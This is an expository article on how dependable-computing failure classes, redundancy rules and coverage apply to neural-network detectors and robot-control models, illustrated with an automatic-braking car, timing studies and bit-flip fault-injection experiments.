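# Failure modes of learned components in safety-critical control systems

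## How dependable computing classifies failures and guards against them

A safety-critical control system is a computer system that controls something that can hurt people, such as a car or an aircraft. Some of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Dependable computing, the study of how computers can deliver service that people can justifiably trust, is much older than such networks. When a joint committee of two engineering bodies began to settle the field's vocabulary in 1980, the components were processors, memories and hand-written programs. Engineers in the field sort component failures into a few classes and have a set of designs for detecting and surviving each class.

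Researchers disagree about whether the failures of learned components fit those classes, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the classes.

One example is a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. Its camera delivers 20 frames a second, one every 50 milliseconds. A neural network, the detector, reads each frame and lists the pedestrians in it, with a distance and a speed for each. It must finish before the next frame arrives. A brake controller, which is ordinary hand-written code, reads the list, decides whether to brake and sends a command to a brake unit at each of the four wheels. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 70 centimetres per frame.

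### The chain from fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which people often use interchangeably. A failure is the event in which a component's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the component's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what caused the error, or what investigators judge to have caused it.

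Suppose a particle of radiation strikes the detector's memory and flips a bit in one of the stored weights. The strike is the fault and the wrong weight is the error. The error spreads through the network's computations on the next frame, and if it causes a pedestrian to be dropped from the list, the detector has failed. The bad list is an external fault for the brake controller. It produces an error in the controller's record of the road, and if the controller then sends no brake command, the controller has failed too. Failures can spread in this way from component to component until they affect the car as a whole and the person in front of it.

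The chain from fault to failure can also stop at any point. Many errors never reach an output. A flipped bit may change only the sixth decimal place of a result, or a restart may overwrite it. A component can also fail without the whole system failing. If the detector leaves a pedestrian off one list but includes them on the next, the detector has failed, but the car brakes only 50 milliseconds later than it should have and probably nobody notices.

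Some faults lie dormant until a particular input activates them. If a detector's training images included hardly anyone pushing a bicycle at night, one could call that gap a development fault that stays dormant until such a person steps into the road. Engineers disagree over whether "fault" is the right word, since nothing in the detector is broken. The 2004 definition of failure can still cover this case, because failure is defined relative to the system's intended function rather than its written specification. A component can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification described the function badly. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise such a failure only after seeing its effects, and may have to argue about whether it was one.

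### Four viewpoints on a failure

The same taxonomy describes every failure from four viewpoints: its domain, its detectability, its consistency and its consequences.

A failure's domain is the aspect of the output that goes wrong, which can be its content, its timing, or both. In a content failure the information is wrong, as when a detector's list leaves out a pedestrian or puts her at 30 metres when she is at 12. In a timing failure the information is right but arrives at the wrong moment, usually too late. When both content and timing go wrong, the taxonomy separates a halt, in which the output stops changing, from an erratic failure, in which output keeps coming but makes no sense. A detector has halted if it sends nothing at all, which is called a silent failure, or if it sends the same list over and over. The repeated list is worse for the brake controller, because an old list showing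 an empty road looks the same as a current one.

Detectability depends on whether a warning accompanies the failure. If low sun blinds the camera and a self-test in the detector raises a flag, the failure is signalled and the brake controller can respond. Without the flag, the failure is unsignalled. Any mechanism that raises such flags can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service, so adding one reduces unsignalled failures but does not eliminate them.

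When a component has more than one receiver, its failure is consistent if all receivers get the same incorrect service, and inconsistent, or Byzantine, if the service differs between them. Inconsistent failures can occur without malice. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004), a set of slides on a computing platform for cars and aircraft without mechanical controls, gives an example from braking. A controller sends a brake command whose timing or voltage is slightly outside the specified range. Every wheel unit accepts the whole specified range, but the units differ a little in how far beyond it they accept commands. The two left units accept the command and brake while the two right units reject it, so the car turns even though all four wheel units are working correctly. According to Kopetz, experiments have produced asymmetric failures of this type.

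The last way to classify a failure is by its consequences, which depend on everything around the component. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where it is orders of magnitude larger. If a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes briefly, the failure is minor on an empty street but may not be with a lorry close behind. Losing the detector's output for half a second matters little if an attentive driver is at the wheel, but is serious if there is no driver.

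Designers use these viewpoints to specify in advance how a component may fail. A fail-silent component fails, to an acceptable extent, only by going silent. A fail-safe component has only minor failures. The two properties coincide in some systems, such as a signal that drops to red when it loses power, but not in all. In the braking car, a silent detector is fail-safe only if something else detects pedestrians. The fly-by-wire aircraft that Kopetz lists among his examples has no mechanical or hydraulic connection to take over if the control system goes silent.

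Usage also varies. In the 2004 taxonomy, "fail-stop" covers any component that fails only by halting, including one that goes silent. Lecture notes from UNSW, the Australian university, reserve "fail-stop" for a server whose clients can tell that it has halted, and call it "fail-silent" if they can't. This difference determines how much work it takes to detect a failure.

### Cristian's classes and how they nest

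For everyday design work, most engineers use a shorter list that originated with the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian. De Florio (2000) restates it in *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*. An omission failure is a missing reply to a request, for example when frame 100 goes in and no list comes out. A timing failure is a reply outside the specified interval, and a late reply is called a performance failure. A response failure is a wrong reply, either because the output value is wrong (a value failure) or because the component has entered a wrong internal state. A crash failure is an omission failure that continues until the component is restarted.

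In dependable computing, "performance failure" means only a late output, and it has that meaning here. In machine learning, "performance" nearly always means accuracy. A network's trainers would therefore take "the detector's performance degrades in rain" to mean that the detector becomes less accurate, while the people who wrote its timing requirements would take it to mean that its outputs arrive later.

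Crashes differ in how much of its memory a component keeps when it restarts, which matters for a detector that tracks people from frame to frame. After an amnesia crash, the tracker starts with an empty memory and has no record of a child who walked behind a parked van a second earlier. After a pause crash, it resumes with the memory it had, which may place the child where she was two seconds ago. After a partial-amnesia crash, some of the memory survives and the rest returns to its starting values. In a halting crash, the component never restarts.

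The classes are not a row of separate boxes. A component that has crashed gives no output for any request from some moment on, so crashing is a special case of omission, in which some requests get no output. An omitted output can count as an output with infinite delay, so omission is in turn a special case of lateness. And lateness is one of the things that can happen when anything can happen, which is the meaning of arbitrary failure. Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, writes the nesting as a chain of sets. Reduced to the classes used here, it reads:

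crash ⊂ omission ⊂ performance ⊂ arbitrary

Videla adds fail-stop at the narrow end and, just inside the widest class, Byzantine failures that message authentication can expose. Crash failures count as omission failures when a component has no memory, never restarts, or restarts where it left off. But a tracker that restarts with an empty memory can then output wrong lists, which are not omissions.

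A component that suffers only value failures always delivers its output on time, so it falls outside the performance class in this chain. Only the arbitrary class contains both value and timing failures. The braking car's detector may deliver 20 lists a second for a year without crashing or delivering a frame late, but that record is no evidence about whether the lists are missing people.

Because the classes are nested, a design that copes with one class also copes with every class inside it. The designer therefore has to choose a failure assumption, which is the set of classes to which the designer assumes the component's failures are limited. A wider assumption makes the design more expensive.

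Cristian and Fetzer (1999), in *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, make a moderate set of assumptions about failures. They assume that a program on a networked computer can crash or be late, and that a message between programs can go missing or be late, but that neither delivers wrong content. To support the last assumption, they sent a very large number of messages with known contents across a network of workstations and found none that arrived corrupted. Where wrong execution by a processor is too likely to neglect, they say, a designer has to add redundancy at a lower level until the assumption holds again.

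Their measurements also show that omissions can come in long runs. On a heavily loaded network they sent three million messages, of which about 2.9% went missing. If the losses were independent, two in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times, and long runs would almost never happen, but one process lost 53 consecutive messages from the same sender. At 20 frames a second, 53 missing lists would leave a brake controller without information for more than two and a half seconds, in which time a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 37 metres.

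### What guards against each class

The standard protection against crashes is a heartbeat and a standby computer. The detector's computer sends an "I am alive" message every 50 milliseconds, and when several in a row are missing, a second computer with its own copy of the detector takes over. A single missing heartbeat may only be a lost message, but waiting for three takes 150 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels about two metres. Cristian and Fetzer describe the same trade-off for timeouts in general, where a longer timeout produces fewer false alarms but slows every response.

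A missing heartbeat also proves less than one might think. On a network that guarantees delivery in time it does mean that the sender has crashed. On an ordinary network the sender may only be slow, or the message may have been lost, and then two computers could both be sending lists, each configured as the active one. Cristian and Fetzer solve this with a permission that expires. Adapted to the car, the standby grants the active computer the right to send lists for 100 milliseconds at a time, and the active computer ignores any grant that took longer than, say, 20 milliseconds to arrive. If the standby stops renewing the grant, it waits

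Duration × (1 + 2ρ) + Δ × (1 + ρ)

before it starts sending lists itself. Duration is the 100 milliseconds, Δ is the 20, and ρ is the most by which a clock can run fast or slow. In their measurements two calibrated clocks drifted apart by about one microsecond per second, so the corrections vanish and the wait is 120 milliseconds. By then the old permission has run out on the active computer's own clock, whether that computer is dead, slow or cut off.

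A watchdog does a similar job inside one computer. It is a hardware countdown timer that restarts the machine unless the program resets it in time. It catches a program that hangs, but not one that outputs nonsense while still resetting the timer on every frame.

Isolated omissions do not require such a drastic response. Each list carries its frame number, so the brake controller can detect a gap, project the known pedestrians forward for a frame or two, and treat a longer gap as a detector crash. Having the detector retry frame 100 makes little sense once frame 101 has arrived.

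A deadline check guards against late lists. Each list carries the time at which the camera took the frame, and the controller discards any list older than 50 milliseconds. The list also needs its frame number. Without it, the controller could treat a late list from frame 100 as the list from frame 101, and every distance in it would be off by about 70 centimetres, turning a timing failure into a value failure. The deadline check instead turns a late list into a missing one, which the controller can already handle.

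Much of fault-tolerant design consists of converting failures from a class that is hard to survive to one that is easier. A checksum turns a corrupted message into a lost one. In the platform Kopetz describes, an independent guardian in the communication network turns slightly mistimed transmissions into silence. Cristian and Fetzer describe turning wrong results into crashes by running two processors in lockstep on the same program and stopping both as soon as their results for an instruction differ.

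The patterns require more work and become less certain when the failure is a wrong value. The simplest is a range check, which rejects impossible values such as a pedestrian height of nine metres or a distance of minus three metres. A comparison with the previous frame catches a little more, such as a person who appears to have moved ten metres in 50 milliseconds, a speed of 200 metres a second. An acceptance test goes further and checks whether a result is good enough to use. For some tasks, such as sorting a list, a good test is much simpler than the task. It is less obvious what the test would be for pedestrian detection, because confirming that an empty list of pedestrians is correct requires establishing that the road is empty, which is the detector's own task.

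The recovery block, which Brian Randell published in 1975, relies on an acceptance test. The system saves its state, runs a primary program and applies the test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state, which undoes any damage the primary did, and runs an alternate program written in a different way. In the braking car, the primary, test and alternate would all have to run within 50 milliseconds. A large network taking 25 milliseconds, a test taking 2 and a smaller network taking 20 would just fit. A related arrangement, Simplex, uses a monitor to switch control from an untrusted controller to a simpler, verified one when necessary.

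N-version programming does not use an acceptance test. Several teams build separate versions from one specification, all versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. The teams work separately because copies of a single version would all contain the same mistakes. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical channels can tolerate physical faults, assuming that pieces of hardware break independently. They can also tolerate elusive programming faults by going back and trying again, because the intricate conditions that trigger these faults seldom recur. If the same input triggers a fault every time, identical channels do not help, and the versions must differ in design.

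Three copies of the detector's trained network, running on separate computers, will normally give the same answer to the same frame. If one computer has a damaged memory, the other two outvote it. But if the network has never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, all three copies make the same error and voting does not catch it. The lockstep pair has the same limitation, because its two processors run the same program and agree on any wrong result that the program itself produces. Different networks may do better, but designers cannot assume that they fail independently. For symmetric systems, in which the redundant components all do the same job, Popov and Strigini report that this assumption has proved unjustified, and experimenters have measured how far separately built versions share their mistakes.

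### How many replicas

The number of replicas a system needs to survive the failure of *f* of them depends on how they can fail.

If replicas fail only by going silent, *f* + 1 of them can tolerate *f* failures, because at least one still sends correct output. For example, a system with two detector computers can tolerate one crash.

If replicas can send wrong values, the receiver has to take a majority vote. In the worst case all *f* failed replicas send the same wrong answer, so the correct replicas must outnumber them. With *n* replicas, that means *n* − *f* > *f*, so the smallest possible *n* is 2*f* + 1. Three detector computers can therefore tolerate one that sends wrong answers. This assumes that the voter works, that every replica received the same frame, and that correct replicas give answers close enough for the voter to match. The last assumption is not trivial when the answers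 are lists of distances in centimetres.

If replicas can fail arbitrarily, including by sending different values to different receivers, a majority of working replicas is not enough when the receivers must agree. Tolerating *f* failures then requires 3*f* + 1 replicas. The case of three computers and one failure shows why. Computer A decides whether to brake and sends its decision to B and C, which control the left and right wheels. B and C then exchange what they received so that they can act alike. The messages are unsigned, so B has no proof of what A sent to C.

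If A fails and sends "brake" to B and "release" to C, B holds "brake" from A and a report from C that A sent "release". B would hold the same two messages if A were working and had sent "brake" to both, but C had failed and reported it falsely. In that case B has to follow A and brake. Since B cannot distinguish the two cases, it has to brake in both. By the same reasoning, C has to release, because it holds "release" from A and a report of "brake" from B, as it would if A were working and B had failed. The left wheels brake and the right wheels do not. No program on B and C can prevent this, because the messages do not contain the information needed to distinguish the cases.

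Adding a fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each receive a value from A, exchange what they received and take the majority of the three values they then hold. If A has failed, the other three still relay their values correctly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. If D has failed instead, B gets the right value from both A and C, which outvote D's false report. The impossibility also extends to larger numbers. If some program could survive *f* failures with only 3*f* computers, each of three computers could simulate *f* of them, and the three would then survive one failure, which is impossible, as shown above. If messages were signed, fewer computers would suffice, because B and C could show each other contradictory orders signed by A.

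Kopetz gives the same three formulas, with the middle one for components assumed to be synchronised. Under more cautious assumptions about how components fail, the same number of components tolerates fewer failures. De Florio gives the example of a system with four replicas, which survives three failures if replicas are assumed only to crash, but only one if they are assumed to fail arbitrarily. However, a single arbitrary failure can bring down a system designed only for crashes, no matter how many replicas are left.

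### When the failure assumption is wrong

The replica counts are proven, but only for components that fail as the designer assumed. The probability that a component that fails will fail in the assumed way is the coverage of the assumption, a concept David Powell introduced. Kopetz points out that coverage limits the dependability of even a perfect fault-tolerant system.

A small calculation shows how strongly. Let each detector computer fail with probability *q* = 0.001 during an hour's drive, and let it stay failed until the drive ends. (Kopetz assumes a rate of this order for passing hardware failures that silence a node.) The designer assumes that the computers are fail-silent and follows the *f* + 1 rule, so the brake controller accepts whichever list arrives first. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of failures that really are silent. The remaining failures produce wrong lists, and since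 nothing checks the lists, one computer that sends wrong ones is enough to defeat the system. With *n* computers that fail independently, the system fails if any of them sends wrong lists or if all of them go silent:

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))ⁿ + (*qc*)ⁿ

Fault-injection experiments, in which engineers deliberately damage a system and record how it fails, can provide a rough estimate of the coverage. Kopetz reports about 50 silent failures for every non-silent one in nodes without an error detector, and about 1,000 for every non-silent one in nodes with a local guardian. These ratios concern hardware faults and transmission timing errors, so they are only rough figures when applied to a detector's lists.

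| Share of failures that are silent | Two computers | Three computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 50 to 1 | 40 in 1,000,000 | 59 in 1,000,000 |

By the designer's calculation, a third computer makes the system a thousand times safer. With 1,000 silent failures for every wrong list, it makes no difference. At 50 to one, it makes the system less safe, because each added computer is another possible source of wrong lists and the design cannot stop them. The three-computer system then fails about 59,000 times as often as the designer calculated. If only half of all failures were silent, two computers would fail exactly as often as one. If hardly any were, as with a detector that delivers its lists on time but misses people, the second computer would offer almost no protection and, under this rule for accepting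 lists, would nearly double the risk.

Adding a voter to the same three computers removes the need to assume that a computer goes silent when it fails. The system then fails when two of the three computers fail, which has a probability of about 3 in 1,000,000 whatever fraction of failures are silent. This is higher than the one in a billion calculated by assuming that every failure is silent, but about twenty times lower than the actual probability for a design that relies on that assumption when one failure in 50 is not silent.

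Designers can estimate coverage by experiment. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) developed a method that uses fault injection to measure how often the protective mechanisms work, then combines the result with a model of how often faults occur. Kopetz refers to millions of such injections over more than ten years, made by software, by radiation and through the pins of chips. He concludes that a critical design must assume any single chip can fail arbitrarily, because an error detector on the same silicon shares its power supply and clock and so is not independent. He also wants a plan, which he calls the never-give-up strategy, for the case in which the whole set of assumptions turns out to be false.

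The voter's figure of 3 in 1,000,000 assumes that the three computers fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues list this assumption separately, as failure independence coverage, alongside the failure mode coverage in the table. If even one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three computers at once, shared failures alone defeat the system in about 10 of every 1,000,000 hours, more than three times as often as independent failures do.

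## Crashes, missed deadlines and hardware faults in neural networks

A neural network runs as a program on a chip, so like any program it can crash, finish late or be corrupted by a memory fault. All sides in the dispute about learned components accept that the established failure classes cover these cases. Networks do differ from older control software in how much their running time varies and in how memory faults affect their output, and experimenters have measured both.

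### How a network halts

Running out of memory is an ordinary way for a detector to crash. On many small computers for vehicles and robots, the main processor and the graphics chip that runs the network share one memory. If a mapping program on the same computer uses too much of it, the detector cannot allocate the memory it needs, and its process ends unless its code handles the error. That code may skip the frame and continue with the next one, in which case the failure is an omission instead of a crash.

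An accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic, can also hang. The program on the main processor sends it a frame and waits for a result that never comes. A heartbeat from another part of that program may continue, so the program should reset its watchdog only after it has sent a finished list. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used a watchdog that waited five seconds for an answer and then switched the accelerator's power off and on. A five-second wait is fine in a laboratory, but a car at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) travels 75 metres in that time, before the network has begun to reload.

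Invalid numbers are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. Computers mark the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, as NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one early in a network can spread to all of its outputs. A detector typically keeps a candidate pedestrian if the confidence score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. Under standard computer arithmetic, that comparison is false for NaN, so the detector drops every candidate and sends an empty list. Because the list arrives on time, the watchdog does not fire, and the brake controller cannot distinguish the list from a report of an empty road. A line of code that checks for NaN and withholds the list turns this value failure into an omission.

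### Why the running time varies

Many networks do nearly the same arithmetic on every frame, but their running time can still vary. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven networks for driving tasks and found large differences between the fastest and slowest runs.

| Network | Task | Mean (ms) | Slowest minus fastest (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
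| YOLOv3 | Object detection | 173 | 57 |
| SSD MobileNetv2 | Object detection | 144 | 70 |
| Mask R-CNN | Object detection | 266 | 104 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 413 | 128 |
| LaneNet | Lane detection | 82 | 282 |
| PINet | Lane detection | 127 | 263 |
| Deeplabv3 | Labelling every pixel | 149 | 19 |

None of these averages meets the braking car's 50-millisecond deadline. Chips have become faster since then, but the variation in run times is the more lasting problem. LaneNet finished within 160 milliseconds more than 95% of the time, but its slowest run took about 340. A designer can allow 340 milliseconds for every frame, leaving about 180 unused on most of them, or set the deadline at 160 and accept that up to one frame in 20 will be late.

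Much of the variation in running time comes from the number of candidate objects. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may contain objects and then processes each one, so a crowded street takes longer than an empty road. Its running time after the main network pass had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects detected. The correlation was 0.43 for YOLOv3, which makes a fixed number of predictions in a single pass.

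Liu and colleagues also added artificial rain to their images. In the heaviest rain, PINet found fewer possible lane markings to work on, so its mean time fell from 229 to 190 milliseconds, which would look like an improvement in a timing log.

Contention for the processor makes running times vary more. Under ordinary scheduling, the standard deviation of YOLOv3's running time was about 2% of the mean when it ran alone and about 15% when a second network ran on the same machine. When the researchers ran two networks and a localisation program together and combined their results, the combined output arrived with an average delay of 773 milliseconds and a worst-case delay of more than ten seconds. On their own, the two networks had averaged 173 and 149 milliseconds. Designers therefore cannot work out the delay of a whole system by timing its networks one at a time. The system tested was a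 research prototype with general-purpose messaging software, so the figures do not describe a production car.

Heat can also cause missed deadlines. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock frequency to prevent damage, which is called thermal throttling. If a detector needs 40 milliseconds at full speed and the clock drops by a third, the same work takes 60, and every frame misses the deadline until the chip cools. A standby computer in the same hot compartment would probably slow down too, so both would fail together. Liu and colleagues fixed the clock at its highest setting, so their ranges exclude this effect. Kučerák and colleagues saw throttling in preliminary tests of their accelerator and cooled it with a fan.

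### Large models that control robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. The median time per call ranged from 77 milliseconds for the fastest model to 6.3 seconds for the slowest.

Size explained little of this. The number of parameters accounted for only 9% of the variance in a fit on logarithmic scales, and two models with 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters differed in speed by a factor of 53. What mattered more was the number of steps in which a model generates its actions:

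time to generate actions ≈ number of steps × time per step

The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its movements as 208 tokens, or small pieces of text, and each token takes a full pass through its language model. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calculates that latency grows in proportion to model size. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, because the 2026 study enlarges a single design, while they compare designs that generate actions in different ways.

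In four of the configurations, the number of tokens also depends on the scene, and latency varied by 12% to 122% across 24 frames of one episode. For a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, the only useful upper bound on latency may come from limiting the length of its output.

A model can also keep pace with a robot and still respond late. Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it spends less than 50 milliseconds per action, and 10 of 19 configurations met that threshold on the Jetson. One of the models, π0.5, produces 50 actions per call, and in its standard test the robot carries out all 50 before the next call. At 20 actions a second, the robot moves for two and a half seconds based on one observation, so the last command arrives on time but relies on an image more than two seconds old.

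Specialised software and 4-bit weights cut the time per call from 318 to 44 milliseconds in a version of π0.5 that produces ten actions. But Xu and colleagues also found that compiling the model, the first step in that speed-up, changed its actions and could reverse a command to the robot's gripper. Engineers who fix a timing failure this way therefore have to test the model's outputs again.

### What 150 milliseconds costs

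*LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a model that guides small aircraft, with timings close to those of the braking car. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an older computer related to the Thor, it produces a single action token in 50.65 milliseconds and a one-sentence description of the scene in about 150 milliseconds. The action takes priority, and the description runs in the background at a lower rate.

Suppose the braking car had to wait those 150 milliseconds. At 15 metres a second it travels

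15 m/s × 0.15 s = 2.25 m

before the brakes can respond to what the camera saw. If the car slows at 7.5 metres per second squared and would otherwise have stopped just in front of the pedestrian, it now reaches her with 2.25 metres of braking still to go. Its speed at that point is √(2 × 7.5 × 2.25), or about 5.8 metres a second, which is 21 kilometres an hour.

The delay does not necessarily reduce the number of lists sent. A computer that processes three frames at once can send 20 lists a second, each 150 milliseconds old, and a heartbeat monitor would not detect the delay.

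### Inputs that slow a detector down

An attacker can slow down an object detector. Many detectors propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then use non-maximum suppression to compare them and keep the best one for each object. In common implementations, the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, showed that adding a crafted pattern to an image can make the detector pass many boxes that contain no objects to this step. The detector still finds the real objects, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

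*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects slowdowns that researchers have measured in detectors and trackers. In one experiment, the number of boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000, and the detector's time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also lost 82% of its original detections, so its output was wrong as well as late. Trackers, which match each frame's detections to stored objects, can slow down far more. Under the SlowTrack attack, a tracker stored nearly 1,700 supposed objects instead of about 20, and its time per frame rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

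Most of these experimenters altered digital images rather than real scenes, and a re-test has cast doubt on how widely some of the results apply. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues tried four published attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that attacks made for one version did not work on another. They also calculated that no attack could use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if suppression runs on a graphics chip, because the detector limits how many boxes it passes on. That is reassuring for systems with such budgets, but the braking car has only 50 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, an attack could still delay YOLOv5 by two seconds because its limit is 25,000 boxes, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 keeps the delay under half a second.

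Such a limit is also the most general defence, provided that it applies before suppression, the slow step. Limiting the number of objects in the finished list gives the tracker some protection, but suppression has already run by then. A limit that prevents a late list may also discard the box around a real pedestrian, leaving the pedestrian out of the list.

### What a flipped bit does

Cosmic radiation, low supply voltage or an electrical disturbance can flip a stored bit. If the bit belongs to a weight, the error affects the processing of every frame until someone reloads the network. If it belongs to an activation, an intermediate value that the network computes for each frame, processing the next frame normally overwrites the error.

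The effect depends strongly on which bit flips. A common number format uses 32 bits, of which one gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two) and 23 give the fraction. Take a weight of 0.5:

| Flipped bit | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

A bit flip in the fraction of a floating-point weight will almost certainly never matter, but a flip in the highest exponent bit can produce a number that dominates every sum it enters. That bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight enormous. The 8-bit integer formats that many accelerators use have no exponent, and the worst single flip moves a weight by half the format's range.

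Experiments agree with this arithmetic. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) flipped every bit of every parameter in turn in eight networks that recognise handwritten digits, and measured the share of its accuracy that each network lost. Most of the serious damage came from flips in exponent bits.

Engineers sort the results of fault-injection experiments into masked faults, which leave the output unchanged; silent data corruption, in which the output is wrong without warning; and crashes or hangs. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a tool that runs these experiments in software and records each fault precisely enough for others to reproduce it on a single image.

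The proportions depend on how the experimenters choose their faults. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system for the weight bits whose corruption changes the driving most, and for the moments when it is most dangerous. They found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the strongest baseline. A less targeted search can therefore miss many dangerous bits, though the result does not measure how often radiation would hit one of them.

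### An experiment on an Intel inference stick

Flipping bits in software doesn't test the parts of a chip that hold no weights or activations, such as the circuits that track the next instruction. Kučerák and colleagues therefore disturbed a real USB accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. In each trial, they held a one-millimetre coil over the chip and fired a single 160-nanosecond electromagnetic pulse, either one second before or one second after the stick began classifying a set of 512 photographs. They ran 256 trials at each timing for each of three image classifiers, reloading the network between trials.

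The trials fell into four classes. In the first, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal. In the second, it changed by up to 50 points. In the third, it fell by more than 50 points, to below 5%, and stayed there until the network was reloaded. In the fourth, the stick stopped giving valid results and needed its power switched off and on.

| Outcome, by network and timing of pulse | ResNet-18, during | ResNet-50, during | VGG-11, during | ResNet-18, before | ResNet-50, before | VGG-11, before | Total |
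| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 146 | 122 | 64 | 175 | 138 | 91 | 736 |
| Minor change | 1 | 7 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 109 |
| Collapse until reload | 61 | 79 | 48 | 47 | 68 | 75 | 378 |
| Hang | 48 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 50 | 30 | 313 |

Of the 800 pulses that had an effect, 313 (39%) caused a hang. After the other 487, the stick kept returning answers without an error message. If these proportions held for the braking car's computers, the assumption that a damaged accelerator goes silent would be correct in only 39% of failures. By the earlier coverage formula, two such computers without a voter would fail about 1.2 times as often as one. By contrast, Kopetz's figure for nodes without an error detector was 50 silent failures for every non-silent one.

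The 39% figure cannot be taken as the rate to expect on the road, because the researchers had only one stick and chose a spot on the chip where pulses often changed the accuracy and seldom caused a hang. Over the middle of the chip, hangs were the most common result. Strong pulses from a nearby coil also do not reproduce the frequency of natural faults. The experiment does show that a damaged accelerator can keep producing wrong outputs for as long as it runs.

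The pulse caused about as many collapses when the stick was idle (190) as when it was working (188), so checking the network only when it is loaded is not enough.

### Which protections catch which faults

The watchdog detected every hang in these trials, and switching the power off and on restored the stick each time, but the silent faults need other protections.

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each word of data. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. It protects weights while they are in memory, but not the circuits that multiply and add them. It has to be built into the hardware, so an engineer cannot add it to a finished accelerator.

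Range limits on activations are implemented in software. The engineer records the highest and lowest values that each layer produces on normal data, and the running network replaces any value outside those bounds with the nearest bound. If a layer normally stays between 0 and 12 and a flipped exponent bit produces 10³⁰, the next layer receives 12. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reports tests with two to five random bit flips at once. The limits reduced the average share of silently wrong results from 47.55% to 0.87% in two image classifiers, and from 58.38% to 6.97% in two networks for automated driving. The gain may be smaller in the driving networks because even a modest disturbance can shift a continuous output such as a steering angle, whereas a classifier's answer changes only when a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

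Range limits cannot catch a wrong value that lies within the normal range, and such values are common. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the complete outputs for 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them, the output values reached the limits of the chip's number format, far outside their usual range, and the network gave the same answer for every photograph. A check on the size of the outputs would have flagged these 12 but not the other 10, in which the values looked normal and the answers were mostly wrong.

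Repeating the computation catches some of the remaining faults. Processing the same frame twice and comparing the results will usually catch an error that affected an activation in only one run, but not a damaged weight, because both runs use it. Comparing the results with those from a second accelerator that has its own copy of the weights would reveal the damage, and a third accelerator would allow a majority vote. Repetition also takes time. If a detector needs 25 milliseconds per frame, running it twice uses all 50 milliseconds available to the braking car.

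Kučerák and colleagues recommend a less demanding test for damaged weights, in which the system periodically gives the network a stored image and compares its output with the known correct one. Reloading the network fixed every collapse they observed. With one test a second, however, up to 20 wrong lists could reach the brake controller before the test found the damage, and the car would travel 15 metres in that time. The test can also miss damage that does not change the network's output for the stored image.

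All of these protections compare the network with itself in an undamaged state, so they do not flag a detector that never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night. Every weight has the value that training gave it, every activation is within its limits, and the stored test image produces the right answer. When such a person steps into the road, the list of detected objects reaches the brake controller after 40 milliseconds, well within the deadline, but the list omits the person.

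## The view that the existing classes are enough

When a detector omits a person pushing a bicycle from its list of detected objects, researchers in dependable computing classify the omission as an unsignalled value failure. Some engineers consider this description complete. They think machine learning has introduced new ways for a component to go wrong internally, but no new kinds of failure in what it delivers to the rest of the car.

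### From new faults to an old failure

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) make the argument most directly in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, meaning safety from malfunctions of electronics and software. It requires analyses such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part can fail, the possible causes and the harm that could follow. Salay and colleagues asked whether such an analysis needs new kinds of entry when a part is a trained network.

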